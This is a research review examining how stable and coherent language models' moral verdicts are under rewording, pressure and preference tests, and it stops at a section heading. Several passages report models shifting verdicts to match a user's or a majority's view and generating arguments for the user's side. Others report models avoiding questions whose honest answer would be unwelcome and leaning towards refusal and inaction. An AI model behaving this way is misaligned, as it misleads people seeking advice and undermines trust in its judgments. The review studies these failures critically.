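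The statistic behind the claim of a fixed style is also weaker evidence than it appears. The paper reports an intraclass correlation above 0.90 across the dilemmas, but the version it uses measures whether the models keep their positions relative to each other from one dilemma to the next. A dilemma that raised every model's score by a full stage would leave the correlation unchanged. The narrow range of average scores is better evidence, but the scores come from judge models that may favour high-sounding language.

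The paper also reports that some models justify their choices with higher principles than the choices seem to reflect. This mismatch was smallest in two large reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, as one would expect if reasoning training ties verdicts more closely to reasons. But measuring the mismatch requires assigning a Kohlberg stage to the choice itself, and Kohlberg's scale classifies only the reasons for a choice. For example, two models could both reason at stage 6 about the stolen drug and still disagree about whether the theft was wrong.

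## Whether verdicts survive rewording and pressure

A firm answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence of a firm view, because the wording may have produced the answer. For example, a model might always answer no both when asked whether to help the dying mother end her life and when asked whether to refuse her request.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral tests were highly sensitive to changes as simple as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". MoralChoice's QF-C score measures this kind of sensitivity across six question forms. Later experiments make larger changes by retelling the whole story, reversing the question or adding someone else's opinion.

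### Answering no to opposite questions

Models' moral verdicts tend to change with the wording of a question, though less starkly than in the example of the mother. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One study adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about both an action and its opposite. The models leaned towards "no" in both versions. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two versions, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

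The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. When self-interest conflicted with helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. Omission bias may therefore account for some of the closed models' firm preference for refusing the mother's request in MoralChoice, since refusing is also the option of not acting.

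The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). So training a model to be a chatbot can make its answers depend more on the wording, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of that training is responsible. The research also can't show whether size or reasoning training would help, because none of the four models in the main comparison had reasoning training and they differed in much besides size.

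### Retelling the same conflict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested rewording on a much larger scale. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit posts in eleven ways and collected 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts from four other models. They counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original post.

Surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Persuasive edits, which added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%. Rewrites meant to change the narrator's viewpoint flipped 24.3%. The researchers also varied the instructions by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message developers use for standing instructions.

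| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint rewrites | Flips with explanation first | Flips with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the surface flips as largely noise, because three runs on an unedited post also disagreed in 4% to 13% of cases. But three runs are more likely to disagree with one another than a fourth run is to differ from their majority. If a model gives the less common of two verdicts with probability q, three runs disagree with probability 3q(1 − q). A fourth run differs from their majority with probability q(1 − q)(1 + 4q(1 − q)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. Rerunning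 GPT-4.1 on the same posts should change only about 1% to 3% of its verdicts, well below the 7.3% that changed after surface edits. Of the four models, only DeepSeek V3 had a surface flip rate that noise alone could explain.

Most of the instability in the viewpoint result may come from removing the forum's language, with the change of viewpoint adding a smaller amount. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept them that way. It mainly removed the forum's language, so that "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault". This rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The labels for the verdicts also changed, from the forum's acronyms to plainer descriptions.

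Of the flips after rewriting, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame, which would matter to someone asking for advice. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the new sentence, unlike a changed acronym, gives information about the narrator's attitude.

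Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions while keeping each post the same. Across 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the three structured formats (verdict first, explanation first and system prompt) agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the format affects verdicts more than anything they changed in the story. Their sample exaggerates the difference, though, because it has equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. In the full collection, which produced the 7.5% and 24.3% figures, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The 1,200 posts were therefore more prone to flips than the full collection.

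A model that gives consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated may still change many of them when the prompt is rearranged. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, but moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model. All four were general-purpose chat models from different developers, so comparing them is of little use for judging the effect of size.

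### Whether unstable verdicts mark hard cases

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether the spread of a model's repeated answers predicts which verdicts will flip. For 200 posts, they calculated the entropy of the verdicts from fourteen runs and took the reference verdict from a separate run. Verdicts flipped more often on posts with higher entropy in all four models, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. On their scale, where an even split between two verdicts scores 0.43, the predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

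They infer that the spread identifies morally ambiguous cases, where a small change in framing can change the verdict. But some of this relationship would appear without any rewording. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65–35 between two verdicts, so two runs on the same text would disagree about 46% of the time. Keeping the reference run separate doesn't remove this effect, because that run is also a random draw.

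The low-entropy posts are more surprising. An entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 98–2, so two runs on the same text should disagree only about 3% of the time, but the predicted flip rate after rewriting was at least 15%. Near-unanimous verdicts on one version of a post were therefore far from certain to survive a rewrite.

Different models had trouble with the same cases, which is better evidence that the instability partly reflects the cases themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched the written reasoning of three reasoning models for places where a model checked its conclusion or reconsidered an alternative. When one model did this on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% of the reasoning overall. The models agreed on 24.6% of the posts with the most checking and 81.7% of those with the least. If the checking were just one model's habit, it would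 be unlikely to be concentrated in posts on which the models disagree.

### Reasoning models and rewording

These reasoning models still changed some of their verdicts after rewording. On the 1,200 posts, the overall flip rate was 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

QwQ-32B checked its own reasoning in 63% of cases, yet its verdicts were the least stable of the four models. Surface edits alone flipped 26.9% of them, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for the other models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe QwQ as cycling through alternatives with phrases such as "but wait" without settling on a consistent conclusion, and call this reasoning performative. Checking might make a verdict less stable by giving the model more chances to change direction. But models also check more on difficult posts, where their verdicts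 would be unstable anyway, so the association doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable. Only three models had visible reasoning, so QwQ's instability could also have some other cause.

The paper compares the reasoning models' average flip rate of 19.4% with the ordinary models' 22% to 28% disagreement between structured formats, and concludes that reasoning gives no large gain in stability. This comparison is loose because the ordinary models' figures come from 100 unedited posts, while the reasoning models' come from the full sample of original and rewritten posts. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are the closest pair. R1's 18.7% is lower than V3's 27% with the explanation first, but almost the same as V3's 19% with a system prompt. Claude's 18.3% with extended thinking is higher than the ordinary version's 13% and 11%. A fair test would make the same changes to the same posts for both models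 in each pair.

Himmelreich's trolley experiment also had mixed results. He swapped the order of the permitted answers from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". On the footbridge problem, this made little difference to GPT-4o, but the share of no answers rose from 40% to 66% for o3 and from 12% to 46% for o3-mini, mainly because both models gave fewer refusals. Neither model reversed its verdict overall. The effect on these reasoning models depended heavily on the dilemma. On the original trolley problem, the same change moved o3's yes answers only from 86% to 94%.

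### Yielding to experts and majorities

A model that never changed its verdicts would pass all these tests, but some verdicts should change. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured changes both toward and away from the correct answer. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each, taking the correct answers from existing benchmarks. Before some questions, they added a note that experts, or most respondents, had endorsed one option. The note gave no reasons.

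Kim and Flanigan count a change as harmful if the model abandons a correct answer after a misleading note, and as beneficial if it corrects a wrong answer after a helpful one. They divide the beneficial rate by the harmful rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model follows good advice more readily than bad, and a ratio of 1 means it follows both equally readily. Across the nine models, the ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan call this near-equal response to good and bad moral advice "direction-blind" compliance.

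However, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before anyone added a note, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which may point to a problem with the questions or their labels. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the questions it got "right" and "wrong" are effectively two random halves of the same set. The note contradicts the model's first answer in both halves, so the model should yield about equally often in each, giving a ratio near 1 however good its moral judgment is. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that models can't recognise good moral advice, although the flip rates still show how easily a note without reasons can change a verdict.

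Kim and Flanigan found no relationship between these harmful changes and general capability, which they measured by accuracy on the factual questions. But models from the same family tell a more varied story. These are the rates for strongly worded notes on moral questions:

| Smaller → larger model | Harmful changes | Beneficial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B → 3B | 11.5% → 67.9% | 12.5% → 62.2% |
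| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 38.2% → 10.4% | 36.5% → 12.4% |
| Qwen3, 14B → 32B | 43.4% → 36.0% | 44.5% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 68.2% → 13.1% | 62.4% → 15.3% |

In three of the four pairs, the larger model changed its verdict less often under pressure. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, but GPT-4o mini is the smaller product.) Both the harmful and beneficial rates were lower, so the larger models were firmer but not clearly more selective about when to change. An instruction to judge independently of outside opinion had the same effect, cutting the average harmful rate from 37.1% to 16.3% and the beneficial rate from 36.8% to 17.2%.

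High decisiveness gave surprisingly little protection against misleading notes. In the seven models whose token probabilities were available, a misleading note overturned 41.2% of correct moral answers with a starting probability above 0.9, compared with 19.3% of equally confident factual answers and only 19.6% of moral answers with a starting probability below 0.5. These figures pool the models, however, so they may partly reflect which models tend to give high probabilities. For example, GPT-4o mini could have raised the 41.2% figure if it was both very decisive and very compliant.

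Reasoning before answering made GPT-4o more likely to give in to pressure. When a note cited authorities for the wrong moral answer, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 10% of the time if it replied directly, 32% if it first wrote one or two sentences of reasoning, and 56%, in a smaller set of trials, if it could reason at length. Across all nine models, short reasoning raised the average rate of harmful switches from 37.1% to 50.7%, though the rate fell in three of them. The rate of beneficial switches rose to 51.0%.

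Stronger wording in the notes produced more harmful changes, so the notes had an effect. But reasoning can also change an answer when there is no note, and these rates don't separate the two causes. Kim and Flanigan had a model classify 500 examples of reasoning that ended in a harmful change. It classified 81.6% of the moral examples as cases where the note had influenced the argument itself. In most of the others, the argument favoured the correct answer, but the tested model still chose the one in the note. Longer reasoning can therefore give an outside opinion more influence by supplying arguments for it. GPT-4o is not reasoning-trained, and asking it to reason doesn't reproduce the effects of reasoning training.

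### Verdicts over a conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two universities simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas for *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

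Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect on the advice, and relevant new facts changed it by up to 0.66 points on average. But swapping the order of two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10% to 24% of cases.

Some of these reversals may be noise. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0 but couldn't afford repeated runs, and a tiny change can reverse advice that is close to neutral. But noise should push the advice in both directions equally, and all four models tended to favour whichever reason came last when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. When both reasons appeared in one message, their order had no significant average effect.

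Some models also deferred somewhat to the user. When the user began by saying which option seemed right, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In individual cases the shift was as large as 1.5 points. Claude showed no significant shift. Tennant and colleagues call the shift "moral deliberative sycophancy" because the models adjusted their justifications as well as their verdicts. A small shift may be reasonable in everyday dilemmas, where what the user wants can be morally relevant, but it is harder to defend when the model produces arguments only to support the user's opinion.

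Claude's stability had a drawback in one set of dilemmas, about risky decisions by AI agents. New reasons for acting moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average, although it still responded to reasons against acting. Unchanged advice can reflect good judgment if the new information is an irrelevant opinion, but rigidity if it is a relevant fact.

All four models used their default thinking modes. The study therefore shows that recent reasoning models are still sensitive to the order of a conversation, but not whether reasoning makes them more or less sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of order reversals, at 22.3%. Its successor had a lower rate, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to size or reasoning training.

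### Contradictions within one ethical framework

Rewording might also make a model switch between ethical theories, for example by drawing attention to a duty in one version and to consequences in another. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to remove this source of variation by keeping to one framework at a time (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). They wrote three prompts for each framework in each of four scenarios and gave all 36 to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They translated the answers into logical statements with help from Gemini and human annotators, then checked each pair for contradictions.

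Their headline figure of 78% (seven of nine pairs of answers) is the average contradiction rate under deontology for one scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia to spare her from learning again that her husband has died. Across all four scenarios, the deontological prompts produced contradictions in 25% of pairs, and in two scenarios they produced none.

Even the seven pairs are doubtful evidence of contradiction. One prompt describes the lie as violating the duty to tell the truth and asks whether this is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and asks the same question. The prompts are about opposite actions and are worded to favor opposite conclusions, so they test resistance to leading questions as well as consistency.

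The method can also count a difference in emphasis as a contradiction. Llama's answer to one prompt was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to the other was that the choice depends on weighing honesty against harm. A person could easily accept both, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as inconsistent because the first describes what the decision rests on while the second states an obligation.

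GPT-OSS-20B was the largest of the three models and the only one built for reasoning. It gave contradictory answers in 17% of the deontological pairs, the same as Mistral 7B, and in 25% of the utilitarian pairs, compared with Mistral's 8%. Each model was tested on only twelve pairs per framework, so the utilitarian gap is a difference of two pairs, far too few to show whether size or reasoning training affects consistency.

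## Whether verdicts on different cases fit together

A model can give the same verdict on a case regardless of wording and still give inconsistent verdicts across different cases. The simplest inconsistency is a preference cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model's preferences cover every pair of options and contain no cycles, we can rank the options from best to worst and give each a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options.

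Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 language models, 18 open and 5 closed. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and made the models choose which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and usually collected ten answers per prompt.

Most of the outcomes are not moral dilemmas. The published examples include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. Ranking these outcomes doesn't require a position on a dilemma such as assisted dying. A consistent ranking also wouldn't rule out moral uncertainty, since an agent can weigh several moral theories and still rank its options consistently.

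The models' choices varied between runs, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with a normal distribution. Outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If both variances are 0.5 and the averages differ by 1, the model prefers the better outcome 84% of the time.

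Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply with capability and was below 1% for the largest models. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

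### How noise creates cycles

Cycles can become rarer without any change in a model's ranking. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, and follows this ranking with probability q on each pair, independently. It can produce a cycle by following the ranking on the two neighbouring pairs and reversing x and z, which has probability q²(1 − q). It can also reverse both neighbouring pairs and get x and z right, which has probability q(1 − q)². These add up to

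q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

| Probability of following the ranking | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

A model that always follows the ranking has no cycles, while one that answers at random has cycles in a quarter of triads, even though we assumed both have the same ranking.

Real models are usually more confident when comparing outcomes that are further apart in utility, which makes cycles rarer still. In the fitted utility model, three outcomes with average utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and variances of 0.5 form a cycle about 4% of the time. Doubling the averages to 0, 2 and 4 preserves the ranking but reduces the cycle rate to below 0.1%. Preference training or a lower temperature could have much the same effect by making existing preferences more extreme.

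Decisiveness alone doesn't prevent cycles. A model that chose the winner of each pair by coin toss and then kept to that choice would be perfectly decisive, but a quarter of its triads would still be cyclic. So a cycle rate below 1% is good evidence that the largest models follow some ranking on these outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that they have better-ordered values than smaller models, which may have similar rankings but give noisier answers.

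Some of this noise comes from the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably interpret the constant "A" as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. They averaged over the two orders, which counts such answers as an even split and made the utility model fit better. But a small model that often answers "A" out of habit would also seem indifferent, so part of the rise in decisiveness could come from larger models having less of this habit.

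Other results in the study suggest that the rankings aren't only a product of the survey. The researchers could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity as it read the outcome's description, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. More capable models also had more similar utilities, but less noise would raise the correlation between two models' measured utilities even if their underlying rankings stayed the same.

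### Rankings of moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested moral coherence more directly, using moral choices and no random sampling. It covered GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each model chose the morally worse of two wrongs, each described in one sentence. The wrongs violated seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so chance variation between runs could not create cycles.

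The researchers tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferred options were consistent with a single ranking of the principles. The model also followed that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which were GPT-5.2's. A model can be fairly coherent without being very decisive. DeepSeek had a consistent ranking in 9 of its 12 sets, but it never followed the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.

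A score of 36 out of 60 is far above chance. If a model favoured one side of each pair at random, its 21 choices would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets. The test is also strict, because a set fails if one of its 35 triads is cyclic. If each of the 24 failing sets had just one cyclic triad, the overall cycle rate would be 1.1%, close to the figure for the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study, though the true rate could be higher.

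The rankings were much less stable than this suggests. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, which hid the instability. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Human raters also judged the descriptions of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how severe the descriptions were.

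The study also tested whether split answers could come from a mixture of rankings. Someone torn between moral theories might answer from one theory on one occasion and another on the next. Their choices would vary, but within limits. For example, if they always judged x worse than y and y worse than z, every theory they drew on would rank x worse than z, so they could not be evenly split between x and z. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Most of the models' split answers therefore don't seem to come from switching between moral theories, although a habit of favouring the option in one position could also have broken the pattern.

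Earlier work found only limited coherence on moral questions. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five moral claims, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model did this 161 times, each time choosing from a different list of 100 combinations of ratings. Seror then checked how well each model's choices fitted a single utility function. Seven models did better than 95% of simulated random choices, compared with the two or so expected by chance. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B as well as Qwen1.5 110B and a version of GPT-4, so a model didn't need to be large to pass.

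### Choosing a task and then doing it

Ranking imaginary outcomes has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. In one experiment, the tasks were Quora-style questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. In another, they were pieces of professional work from 44 occupations.

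More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. On the Quora-style questions, a broad index of capability correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate and at 0.51 with the strength of preference. These findings agree with Mazeika and colleagues' results and extend them to choices that determine what a model does next.

Part of the trend comes from position bias. Wang and colleagues placed the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would have cycles in about a quarter of triads. When they excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for the questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For the professional tasks, it was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. The researchers prefer the full sample because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable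 for measuring how predictable a model is, but a weaker position bias doesn't show that a model's values fit together better.

Reasoning may also explain part of the trend with capability. The six least capable models in the sample answered without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could decide to. Models that could reason had much less position bias, averaging 94 points on the study's scale for questions, compared with 230 for the others.

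All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features equal, a model would choose a question of this second kind only about 14% of the time over one whose honest answer would not be unwelcome. The models might avoid some ethical questions for the same reason, or they might have learned in training that ethical questions are risky to answer. In either case, a model could still be sure what is right. Forced-choice surveys like MoralChoice would not show this avoidance.

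### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that coherence grows with capability in *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the MINT lab. They argue that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, the researchers turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into seven-step ladders. The original outcome was in the middle, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones. In an invented example, a ladder about receiving an apartment might run from a damp room to a spacious home with a view. People reviewed the ladders, and the researchers kept only those whose order GPT-5.5 could recover.

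They then compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, and the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome was that step's win rate. A ladder and a fixed statement together give a curve of seven win rates, and each model had 3,000 such curves. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

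The share of curves that pass is called strict monotonicity. The study measured it for six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it. Reasoning helped all three GPT models a lot but Claude and Nemotron only a little, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. When reasoning was on, the prompt also told the model to take its time and reason through the question, so the gains are not purely an effect of the reasoning setting.

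When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one in 91% to 99% of trials. The failures appeared when they compared each step with something else, so a model might prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to a fixed statement, and the statement to step 5.

### Why the two tests disagree

This last pattern is a preference cycle. Much of the difference between the many failures in the ladder test and the few cycles Mazeika and colleagues found comes from how the studies count. A ladder has 21 pairs of steps, and each pair forms a triad with the fixed statement. If each triad independently had a 1% chance of being cyclic, about 19% of curves would contain at least one cycle, close to the 20% on which Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning failed.

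Neighbouring steps are also more alike than a kayak and an asteroid, so a model has to make finer distinctions. A curve can fail even without a cycle. If a model chose step 4 over the fixed statement in 14 of 20 trials and step 5 in 13, the curve would fail even though the model favoured both steps.

The range of models also matters, because coherence might rise quickly among weak models and then level off. Mazeika and colleagues included older models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas the smallest model in the ladder study had 3 billion and dated from late 2025. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which could also make a small model more coherent than expected for its size.

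One objection to strict monotonicity is that it is too harsh, because one small dip fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, a 9% chance of one at each of the six transitions would lower the score to 57%. Ajayi and colleagues respond with measures that tolerate small dips. On average, the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend. They argue that the models do respond to the steps but fail to keep them in order. But these figures also support the objection, because they show that most curves have roughly the right shape. Counting only the statistically significant dips would be more informative.

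The test can also be too lenient. A flat curve passes, so a model that preferred the fixed statement to all seven steps would get full marks. That preference is sensible if the statement is about saving a child and the ladder is about apartments, but it doesn't show whether the model can order the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score with reasoning, but only 58% of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any model.

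Flat curves might also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a significant upward trend fell for all three GPT models (from 86% to 77% for Nano). Nano's improvement can't all come from flat curves, because at least 35% of its curves must have both passed and had a significant trend with reasoning, compared with at most 25% without it. The published percentages don't show whether this share rose for Mini and the standard model, so some of their higher scores could reflect firmer preferences that none of the seven steps was enough to change.

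The scores also differed by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 38% on ladders about personal freedom, 40% on religion and 68% on life and species. With reasoning, the first two barely changed, at 39% and 43%, while life and species rose to 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This would matter for moral dilemmas, where people also disagree, but the evidence is weak because the study had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, compared with 29 on US politics, its largest category.

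### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Fitted preferences can predict a model's choices very well without motivating it to do anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of utility model to seven language models' choices about policies and about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. On average, it correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had left out of the fitting.

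They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The work was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the two without knowing which was which. The version for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, and there was no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

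The models were capable of better work. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the resulting version won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The consequences of winning could matter too, since work for a sponsor that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught models to oppose, so this may be a learned reaction to obvious harm. Fitted preferences may still affect behaviour. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But preferences that predict what a model will choose may not predict how hard it will work for that choice.

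A model can also rank options consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item and, separately, how much a price would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers.

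These answers should agree. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $500 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $300. The second flight would then need to be $100 cheaper for the person to be indifferent between them. If the model answers $40 instead, the ranking is the same, but no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, especially between the two types of question. They averaged repeated answers and allowed for the remaining sampling error, so random variation alone does not explain the mismatch.

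This experiment had models estimate another person's preferences about purchases, so it doesn't directly test their moral judgments. But some claims about models' values depend on how much more a model values one thing than another, as well as on which it prefers. For example, Mazeika and colleagues used fitted utilities to estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Even if GPT-4o's choices fitted a perfect ranking, that ratio would be meaningful only if the distances between utilities were also stable. The ranking of countries also disappeared when other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer.

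## Whether models say when they are unsure

Someone asking for moral advice notices how sure the answer sounds as well as which option it favours. A model that refuses the dying mother's request in 55 runs out of 100 could describe the case as very close each time, or present every answer as obvious. If reasoning training made models less likely to express doubt, they would sound more certain about ethics even if they weighed the considerations exactly as before.

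### Calibration without an answer key

Researchers often measure calibration on factual questions with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

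This measure doesn't work for ambiguous dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. Researchers could calculate it for easy moral cases, but a model that is rightly certain about those could still be far too sure about assisted dying.

Researchers usually compare the model with the split in human judgments instead. If 60% of people would refuse the mother's request, a model matches them by refusing in 60% of runs or by answering "refuse" with 60% confidence.

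A divided public does not show that the right credence is divided. If a society were split evenly over slavery, nobody in it would be obliged to give slavery a 50% chance of being acceptable. People can also act unanimously while being unsure. If everyone were 60% sure that refusing is right, they might all refuse. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that work on moral uncertainty doesn't directly address how to respond to other people's disagreement, which a separate philosophical literature covers. Disagreement may be a reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on who disagrees and why.

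### Why training can discourage admitting doubt

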